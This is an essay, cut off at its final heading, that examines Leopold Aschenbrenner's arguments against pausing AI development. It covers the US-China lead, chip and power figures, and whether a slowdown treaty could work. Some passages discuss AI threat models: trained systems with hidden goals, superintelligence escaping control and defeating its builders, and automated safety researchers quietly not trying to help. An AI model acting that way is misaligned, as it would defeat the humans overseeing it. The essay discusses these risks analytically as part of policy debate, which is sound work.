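# Leopold Aschenbrenner's case against an AI pause and against conventional AI regulation

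## Aschenbrenner and the two camps he rejected

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that the United States could not simply pause the development of advanced AI, because the Chinese Communist Party might then get to the most powerful systems first. He also had a low opinion of conventional regulation, and expected the government to end up running the effort itself, in what he calls The Project. A pause here means a halt to the development of more capable AI, either by one country alone or by agreement among several. By 2024 the loudest people in the debate wanted either a pause or AI built as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner openly dismissed both groups as unserious.

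He described his career in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on the same day as the essays. He grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19 and did some economics research at Oxford. He then helped give away money at the Future Fund, a foundation that the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried paid for, until Bankman-Fried's fraud came out in November 2022. He next joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend. The standard technique at the time relied on people rating a model's answers, but a superhuman system might produce work that no rater could understand, such as a million lines of code. The team was trying to find a method that would still work for such systems. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 and told employees that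 he had leaked confidential information. He says that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers, and that a major reason for his firing was his memo warning of the company's poor security.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a skilled person can do remotely. Aschenbrenner calls it a "drop-in remote worker". Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. In his account, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research themselves and capability rises very fast. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence before the end of the decade.

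The 2027 date came mostly from extending trends. The computing power used for the largest models had grown roughly threefold a year for almost a decade, and algorithms were improving too. He also thought developers would soon learn to make a model work on a problem for the equivalent of months instead of minutes. He thought that last step could take anywhere from six months to three years.

### The case for stopping

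"Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for people who think advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity. Their worry reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said labs were racing to build systems that nobody, not even their builders, could understand or reliably control. They wanted the pause to be used to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily, but the labs kept going and no government imposed one.

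Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the view its fullest popular statement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior looks right, without specifying its goals. Many different sets of goals can produce the same good behavior in training, so the resulting goals will probably differ from the ones developers intended, and the difference may show only once the system is powerful enough to act on it. A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the matter and energy they live on, and people would lose a contest over those resources. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they would not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international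 treaty that monitors large collections of AI chips and bans research leading toward superintelligence, with states prepared to enforce it by military means.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a much shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support.

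### The case for speed

Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible and regard most safety concerns as obstacles. Many go by "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to found in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Verdon argues from thermodynamics that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use up more of that energy. He sees life, industrial civilization and machine intelligence as successive results of this tendency, and concludes that people should go along with the process and not try to steer it from the top. He also worries that rules written in the name of safety would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Even if the physics is right, it is unclear why anyone ought to want what thermodynamics favors.

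The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from the same year, he dismisses the idea that AI might decide to kill people as a category error, because software did not go through the evolution that gave animals a drive to survive.

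### AGI realism

Aschenbrenner gives each camp a paragraph in *Parting Thoughts*, the last essay of *Situational Awareness*. He grants the doomers "a lot of credit for their prescience", since they were thinking about AGI many years before most people. But he argues that their thinking has become rigid and lost touch with how deep learning turned out, their proposals are unworkable, and they fail to engage with the threat from authoritarian states. He singles out for criticism their claims of 99% odds of doom and their calls for an indefinite pause.

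Aschenbrenner agrees with the accelerationists that "AI progress must continue", but credits them with little else. He calls them dilettantes who talk about American freedom and take dictators' money. He also argues that they do not really believe in AGI, because they have to assume that AI will never amount to more than cool chatbots in order to dismiss the risks. In his view, this makes them the true stagnationists.

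Aschenbrenner rejects both camps in favor of what he calls AGI realism, which has three tenets. The first is that superintelligence is a matter of national security. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon anyone has ever built, and wants people to stop treating it as another Silicon Valley boom. The second is that America must lead. Most of his practical demands are based on this tenet: no simple pause, much more electric power for computing clusters on American soil, much better protection of the labs' secrets from China, and no core infrastructure under the control of Middle Eastern dictators. The third, which he shares with the doomers, is that "we need to not screw it up". People might use the new weapons to destroy each other, or the systems might escape control. He judges these dangers "manageable", but only if serious people take charge of them.

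Much of his disagreement with the doomers depends on that one word. Scott Aaronson's blog post *Situational Awareness*, named after the essays, described Aschenbrenner, his former Superalignment colleague, as much less worried about superintelligence turning everyone into paperclips than about it obeying authoritarian regimes. A commenter signing as jonathan replied that this gets the problem backward, because if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, nobody in Beijing or Washington can wield one. Racing to build it, on this view, is like racing to build a bomb that would ignite the atmosphere. Aaronson, who admires the essays, conceded that Aschenbrenner has "only pretty weak rebuttals" here, such as that alignment had gone better than expected so far.

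Aaronson had his own reason to take the scenario seriously. AI that helps bad people destroy the world may become realistic decades before AI that does so unprompted, and who was ahead during those decades would matter enormously. The argument is decent, but it fits badly with Aschenbrenner's timeline, in which superintelligence follows AGI within a few years. The faster the intelligence explosion, the shorter the period in which the leader's politics matter more than its ability to control the AI.

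### Whether the portraits are fair

"99% odds of doom" roughly describes Yudkowsky's view, but it is a poor description of what many others who want a pause believe. The 2023 signatories asked for a six-month pause, not an indefinite one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, signed the October 2025 statement, yet in a BBC interview in December 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

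Odds like Hinton's are high enough to want a pause. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks a few more years of alignment research would halve it. The delay then raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, and the remaining question is whether it adds more risk than that in other ways, such as by giving China the lead. Aschenbrenner may well be right about how these risks compare, but he doesn't show it by mocking the 99% estimate.

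His charge that pause advocates ignore authoritarian states has not held up well. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes a pause that takes China into account, though the plan may not work. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate very hard for an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing.

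Some of the people worried about AI work in deep learning themselves. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort on tools for pacing, which means running frontier development below full speed without halting it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led Aschenbrenner's old team at OpenAI, added a comment. The signatories want the option to slow down but do not ask for a pause now, so they belong to neither of the camps in Aschenbrenner's essay.

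The accelerationists could also object to Aschenbrenner's portrait of them. Andreessen's dismissal of the risks fits that portrait, but his 2023 essay also names Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk, which is very close to Aschenbrenner's second tenet. Verdon talks of new forms of machine life, which suggests he expects more than chatbots. By September 2026, Venkatesh Rao was defending a slower pace on accelerationist grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, under the slogan "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

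### An earlier argument for speed

Aschenbrenner had a more careful argument about the dangers of slowing down years before the essays. He wrote the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) at Columbia, released it as an Oxford working paper in 2020, and later rewrote it with the economist Philip Trammell. The subject is the hazard rate δ, the chance per unit of time that humanity destroys itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write it as

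δₜ = δ̄ · Aₜ^α · xₜ^β,  with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here δ̄ is a constant, A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume, with the rest given up for safety. Because α is above zero, better technology by itself raises the hazard. Because β is larger than α, the hazard would fall if people held their consumption fixed and put every further gain into safety. A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up nothing for safety while society is poor and a great deal once it is rich, so the hazard first rises and then falls, in what economists call a Kuznets curve. The chance of long-run survival depends on the total area under this curve. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period, which shrinks that area even if the next few years get riskier. In the paper's example, a leap of ten years adds about 0.7 percentage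 points to a survival chance of roughly 65%. All this requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people grow richer; otherwise catastrophe eventually comes however fast growth is.

The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), concludes too quickly that the paper dismantles the case for a technological pause. The result concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas an AI pause would hold back only AI and let other technology, including safety research, advance. The result also assumes that danger comes from possessing a technology. If the danger comes from developing it, the effect of speed on risk becomes ambiguous. The conference slides of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, list building an AI with unknown but immediate impact as an example of this second kind of danger.

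Another objection concerns the assumption of a sensible planner. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to pursue dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Five years later, Aschenbrenner described such a race and urged America to win it.

### The fund and the conflict of interest

By the time of the Patel interview, Aschenbrenner was already launching an investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. The fund, also named Situational Awareness, bet on suppliers of data centers, memory chips and power for the AI boom. According to Hamza Faisal's *AI Is Now Building Itself* (2026), it grew from just over $100 million at its launch in November 2024 to more than $4 billion at the start of 2026, and then roughly tenfold by June.

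Much of this relied on borrowing, reportedly at about four to one. When AI infrastructure stocks fell sharply in July, lenders called for cash and the fund had to sell nearly all its public shares, as Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. The fund lost about two-thirds of its value in one month.

The collapse did not make him more cautious about AI. In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, he reports a 65% loss for the quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year through September, and says he expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Cristian Dina, *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*, 2026). Before then, he expects Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入*,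 2026). He admits in the letter that the curve behind those figures is an assumption, not a fit to data.

Anthropic is also the fund's largest private holding, up about 14.8 times since early 2025, 凤凰网 reports. So he has a lot of money invested in the AI development he says must not stop, and Faisal calls him "not a neutral observer". His financial interest in AI predates the fund. In *Parting Thoughts* he says he went "all-in leveraged long Nvidia" in early 2023, well before he argued in these essays that a pause was unworkable.

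Still, people who expect superintelligence soon will tend to invest in AI companies, so the belief may explain the holdings rather than result from them. A stake in Anthropic also doesn't show how fast someone thinks AI should advance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for pacing the frontier but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted by Lifland). Aschenbrenner appears to have said nothing in public about the 2026 pacing proposals, so his position on slowing down has to be inferred from what he wrote and said in 2024.

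## Whether the United States can pause without losing its lead to China

Aschenbrenner objects to a pause mostly because of China. He never sets out the argument as one chain of reasoning, but its steps appear in several passages of *Situational Awareness*. Whoever has superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and a dictator who had it could make his rule permanent. China has a realistic chance of getting it first. America therefore has to protect its lead, meaning how many months or years its AI development is ahead of China's, and a pause would give up some of that time.

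### From superintelligence to permanent dictatorship

His main evidence for the military advantage is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be enough for a victory as lopsided as the Gulf War.

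He thinks this would work even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough, because AI systems could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time. The far superhuman systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone.

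But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built and deployed its better equipment, whereas a lead in AI research would still have to be turned into weapons. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should stop mattering. The essay is a reply to Dario Amodei, but the question also applies to Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner's answer is the robot factories, which he expects to transform the leader's economy within a decade, but a two-year lead could easily run out before then. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends heavily on hacking, which needs no factories.

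Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing from it. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers could make 7-nanometer chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. Because manufacturing the chips is a small part of a data center's cost, he thought China could afford chips that were much more expensive to make. He expected construction, especially of power plants, to be the main limit on the largest clusters. China had an advantage there because it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

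Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years the Western labs' better algorithms would be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he considered the labs' security so poor that China could steal the key ideas, which somebody could explain in a one-hour call. Worse, China could copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and so have the model itself. If it stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking less care, finish it first.

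The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robots programmed to obey one person would do neither, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants people to remain free to experiment and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent.

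### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner rejects an indefinite pause, but he says that America may have to slow down at critical moments, for example by "delaying by 6 months in the middle of the intelligence explosion" to make sure that its systems are safe. It might also move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research. He wants a big lead partly so that America can "cash in" some of it in this way. He has little hope that a treaty could provide the same time, because either side could secretly race ahead.

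Aschenbrenner cares so much about the size of the lead because it determines whether the United States could pause and still be ahead. If it paused for six months while China kept going, a two-year lead would shrink to a still comfortable 18 months, but a two-month lead would become a four-month deficit, and China would reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner thinks an American government with only a two-month lead would not pause at all, and would race through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety because it feared what China would do with the time.

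This arithmetic assumes that China's pace stays the same. A lead of 24 months means that China, at its present pace, needs 24 months to reach America's current position. If China automates its own research and doubles its pace, it needs only 12 months, and an American delay of six months reduces the lead to six months.

The example also assumes that China steals nothing. If China copies the weights on the first day of the delay, the lead is gone at once, however long it was, and China can spend the next six months improving America's model. On the other hand, the example assumes a complete halt, which shortens the lead more than any other way of slowing down. Six months at half speed would shorten it by three months.

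So his position allows for a temporary pause if America is far enough ahead of China to pause without losing its lead. The evidence on whether it is that far ahead is now much better than what he had in 2024.

### How far ahead America is

Outsiders can't see the labs' unreleased models, so they compare the released ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Raschka takes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better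 open model.

That is the gap between open and closed models, which only roughly matches the gap between China and America. American labs may have reached the same score months earlier in private, as Raschka notes, and Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. Unreleased models matter a lot for Aschenbrenner's argument, since an intelligence explosion would start with the models inside the labs.

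The gap is somewhat different on other measures. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that on another index only one model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher than Kimi in October, by 58 points to 55. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used tests by the research group Epoch AI and found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months for an earlier version of GLM, down from six to ten months for older models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American labs' overall lead at six to nine months.

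The cyber figures are probably the most relevant to a lead's military value, because much of the case that a short lead could be decisive rests on hacking. But all of these estimates are much closer to Aschenbrenner's two-month lead than to his two-year one. On this measure alone, America's lead is too short for the delay he thinks it may need. A six-month halt would leave America three months behind if the true gap is three months, and one month ahead if it is seven.

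In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models to be, at best, equal to those of second-tier American labs. He expected better algorithms to give the West a comfortable lead unless China stole them. That lead did not materialize, and it is unclear how much of this is due to theft, how much to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and how much to good Chinese research. His warning that America could lose its advantage in algorithms has proved more accurate than his default forecast that it would have a large one.

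### Chips and power

His forecast for Chinese hardware has been less accurate. He wrote that 7-nanometer chips were "enough", although he called the number China could make a critical open question. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On these figures, Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

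Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They used the number and size of the rooftop cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

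These figures make Colossus 2 equal to about 1.1 million H100s. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest cluster of 2026 would be equal to a million. He was almost exactly right about how fast America would build but, so far, much too worried about China keeping up. China has nothing close to the largest American cluster. But Horinger is only one site, and a country can spread its chips over many, so China's total computing power isn't necessarily 7% of America's.

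He also overestimated how much electricity alone would help China. China still has the power advantage he described, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, report that its growing power supply could help it narrow the gap. But Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-center capacity of all kinds in America at the end of 2026 and just over 24 in China. China has not outbuilt America in data centers, and it lacks the good chips it would need to use much of its spare power. That could change if it learns to make better chips or gets more foreign ones.

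### Whether more computing power makes a slowdown affordable

The United States has a short lead in models and a large one in hardware. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the hardware lead is the one that matters. The essay defends pacing, which Amodei and other AI executives called for in September 2026. Under Parrack's version, labs would limit the computing power they use for research and keep deploying the AI they have.

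Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but some research steps have to happen in sequence. So if both labs had equally good models, the American lab would do research only about 1.9 times as fast. It could match its rival's speed with two-sevenths of its computing power and spend the rest on safety, security or selling AI to customers.

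The remaining computing power has military and economic uses. If America has nine times as much computing power as China, it could run about nine times as many AI workers, even if both countries' models were equally good. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and puts half of it into research. If a single American lab matched that half unit, America would have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If three American labs each matched it, America would have 15 times as much.

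Parrack also suggests that a slower pace might not reduce overall speed much, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A slower pace would also give the labs time to protect their model weights, and the United States has no real lead if those weights can be stolen.

This is the best answer anyone has given to Aschenbrenner on his own terms. But if American labs do research nearly twice as fast, their lead over Chinese models should be growing, yet AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities was shrinking. Chinese labs may copy enough to make up for their slower research, or following may be easier than leading. Either could remain true during a slowdown. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research. That is plausible, but it would mean that much of the benefit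 of more computing power is still to come.

The nine-to-one ratio could also change, and it already depends on what people count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to America since 2022 and about 10% to China, or roughly seven to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares America's installed chips with everything available to Chinese firms. It projects a twelvefold gap in 2027 if America stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese access to rented American chips and withdraws export licenses. Under a more lenient approach, the gap would be sevenfold in 2027 and only threefold to fivefold by 2030. Beijing could also make its labs pool their chips. Four Chinese labs of the size in Parrack's comparison would together have more computing power than the one American lab.

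And Parrack's argument is for pacing, so it doesn't show that America could stop without losing its lead. With a three-month lead, a six-month halt would put America three months behind. If it then did research 1.9 times as fast as China, it would catch up in a little over three months, after being behind for about six. That would hardly matter in ordinary times, but during an intelligence explosion those could be the months that Aschenbrenner thinks are decisive, and nine times as many AI workers might be little help against much smarter ones.

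### Whether a lead would buy safety

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, admires Aschenbrenner but disagrees with him about nearly everything that follows from alignment being hard. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he calls Aschenbrenner "dangerously wrong and overly optimistic about alignment" and warns that this could lead to "sign errors", measures that make things worse where Aschenbrenner expects them to help. If alignment takes ten years, a two-year lead is too short to solve it, and America would use up the lead and still have a system it can't control. The AI Futures Project thinks many years of slowdown are needed.

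The best reply is that six months would be far more useful in the middle of an intelligence explosion than now. Automated researchers could by then do years of work in six months, and the United States could assign most of them to alignment. If they failed, only a country with a clear lead could decide to wait longer. But this reply depends on trusting safety research done by systems whose own safety is in doubt. They might make honest mistakes that nobody notices, or they might not be trying to help.

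I think the reply works better for some ways of getting a lead than for others. Export controls and better security at the labs lengthen the lead without bringing superintelligence closer, but faster research lengthens it by using up years in which people could have worked on alignment. Mowshowitz adds that faster software research is pointless as long as China can steal the results, although America could still build more hardware. So someone who expects alignment to be hard can agree with much of what Aschenbrenner wants done about China and still reject the race.

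### How bad a Chinese win would be

His argument also depends on a Chinese victory being terrible. He points to the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, pervasive surveillance, threats against Taiwan and Xi Jinping's indefinite rule. This is strong evidence of how the Party treats people under its control, but weaker evidence that it would use superintelligence to rule everyone else. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. He also worries that China would be less careful than America in building superintelligence, though Mowshowitz sees little evidence either way.

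In his defense, the argument doesn't require the Party to be planning world conquest. Every earlier dictatorship has ended, and people could wait for a bad one to fall or help bring it down. If superintelligence makes a regime permanent, even a modest chance of a bad outcome is very serious, because nobody could correct it. Americans can at least vote their leaders out, and courts and a free press restrain those leaders between elections.

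This is a good reason to prefer an American win, but the same technology would weaken those restraints. An American president with a perfectly obedient robot army would also not need soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Aschenbrenner recognizes that anyone with such power would be tempted to use it, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold. That tradition probably makes abuse of this power less likely in America than in China, but it is hard to say how much less likely, because no constitution has faced such a test.

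Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of that difference. In the earlier example, a delay adds five percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. Suppose it also adds 20 points to the chance that China gets to superintelligence first. The delay is then worthwhile if a Chinese win would be less than a quarter as bad as human extinction. Someone who expects a permanent totalitarian state covering the whole world may well put the figure above a quarter, while someone who expects the Party to keep ruling China and mostly leave others alone would put it far below.

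## Whether China and the United States could agree to slow down together

If both countries slowed down by the same amount, neither would have to give up its position. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks any government worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. He adds that climate treaties have done badly, and he considers climate change a much easier problem.

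### Why he expects a treaty to fail

His main worry is breakout, in which a party to an arms agreement races ahead, secretly or suddenly, to gain a decisive advantage. He explained it to Patel by comparing the nuclear cuts that began in the 1980s with total disarmament. Going from 60,000 warheads to 10,000 was stable, he said, because a side that cheated and built another 10,000 would still face certain destruction in a war. At zero warheads, a country that built a single bomb would have everyone else at its mercy, so each side would have a strong reason to cheat and to fear that the other was cheating.

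He thinks fast-changing technology makes agreements unstable in the same way. European states had disarmed after the First World War, and Germany's crash program to build the Luftwaffe gave it a modern air force when the others barely had one. He also mentions the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the main naval powers' battleships, as an agreement that reduced stability. He thinks an AI agreement would be unstable too, because a country three months ahead during an intelligence explosion might simply win.

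Aschenbrenner's Luftwaffe example is weaker than it looks. Germany announced its new air force in 1935, more than four years before the war, and Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany a few months later. The other powers knew about the breach and had time to act. Their failure to do so is a good reason to doubt that countries will enforce a treaty, but Aschenbrenner's argument about AI depends on a cheater being able to win before anyone could respond.

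Patel objected that AI might be easier to police than nuclear weapons. Satellites can see large data centers, other countries can estimate how much power they use, and data centers can't be hidden in the ocean like submarines. A cruise missile could destroy one. Aschenbrenner answered that this makes the situation more dangerous. A country that was about to lose the race would have an enormous incentive to strike before the leader could turn its superintelligence into robots and weapons. He said America might have to protect its data centers with the threat of nuclear retaliation, as it once protected West Berlin, and called that "a terrible option".

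Aschenbrenner's answer describes a race, but Patel had raised the vulnerability of data centers as a point about an agreement. The country that is behind in a race is tempted to attack a vulnerable data center, but under an agreement the same vulnerability discourages cheating, because the cheater could lose the data center before getting anything out of it. This deterrent works only if the other side notices the cheating in time and is willing to attack a nuclear power.

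### The deal he would offer

Aschenbrenner wants a deal with China, but only once both governments can see that America will win the race to superintelligence. By then he wants America to have secured its labs' secrets and built a computing cluster that uses 100 gigawatts of power. America would promise not to use superintelligence against China or interfere in its affairs, and it would share the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and would keep its computing power within an agreed ratio. AI systems would help enforce that ratio. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He expects China to accept because it would know it couldn't win.

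Patel asked why China would wait for that moment. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is just off China's coast, and American data centers have to be built above ground. A government that expected to lose could invade Taiwan or blow up a data center in Arizona. Aschenbrenner conceded most of this, saying that an invasion might look appealing and that China might be able to destroy a data center without anyone proving who did it. His plan therefore has to get through the period he fears most, when America is close to an unbeatable position and China can still act to prevent that.

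If China did wait, it would have to trust a country that no longer needed its consent. Today each country can retaliate if the other breaks a promise, but China would lose that ability once America had a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner suggested to Patel that AIs could help enforce the promises, but China would need some reason to trust those AIs. Mowshowitz thinks the offer would humiliate China by making America's dominance official, and doubts that countries follow their material interests as reliably as Aschenbrenner assumes. He would still make the offer if America ever got that far ahead. America isn't that far ahead now, since its released models lead China's by only months.

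### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race but argue that these assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it.

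America could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. America could try to hide its project, but the huge data centers and many researchers it needs would be very hard to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would have to be so close that America had no time to spare for safety.

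If America got through this period without a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that if AI would give a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both more likely and more dangerous. To overpower every rival, a system would probably have to improve too fast for the others to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If it escaped control, it could defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

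Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to race only if it expects the other to race, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone scores 2 and its rival scores 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it can expect to score 10p by holding back and 1 + p by racing. It should therefore hold back if p is more than one in nine, and even quite poor verification could give it that much confidence.

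*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back but 3.2 if it races alone. This result depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe, which Gan puts at 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. If the risk of racing alone were above 34% and Gan's other values stayed the same, each country would do better to hold back as long as the other did, and the game would become a trust dilemma.

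Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of losing control of AI is manageable, so it makes sense for him to expect cheating on an agreement to slow down. Someone who thinks the winner of the race would probably lose control should expect much less cheating, as long as both governments believe this too. Neither government has acted as though it does.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, from July 2024, accuses him of helping to create the race he describes. It argues that if influential people persuade a government that its survival depends on getting superintelligence first, the government will race even without a serious rival and will find it hard to slow down later. The essay draws on Nathan Sears's study of how great powers have handled threats to all of humanity. They tended to fail when they treated the threat as a national defense issue, as with the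 early plans for international control of atomic energy. They did better on the hole in the ozone layer, which they came to see as a common danger.

Other critics think China might never have treated AI as a military race without cues from Washington. The Chinese government doesn't seize every technological advantage it could. For example, when the scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. On this view, the danger is that Washington adopts Aschenbrenner's outlook and Beijing then copies Washington, which could happen even if Xi Jinping never reads Aschenbrenner.

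Aschenbrenner says he is mostly predicting what governments will do, not recommending it. He has a point, because militaries would have taken an interest in AI that can break into computer systems even without his essays. But he also told Patel that he "wouldn't want to wake up the CCP more", which suggests he thinks talking about a race has some effect. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, though it's unclear how much his essays influenced the recommendation. The objection that such talk encourages a race was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because Chinese labs are already close behind and would not stop competing if Americans stopped talking about one.

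### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

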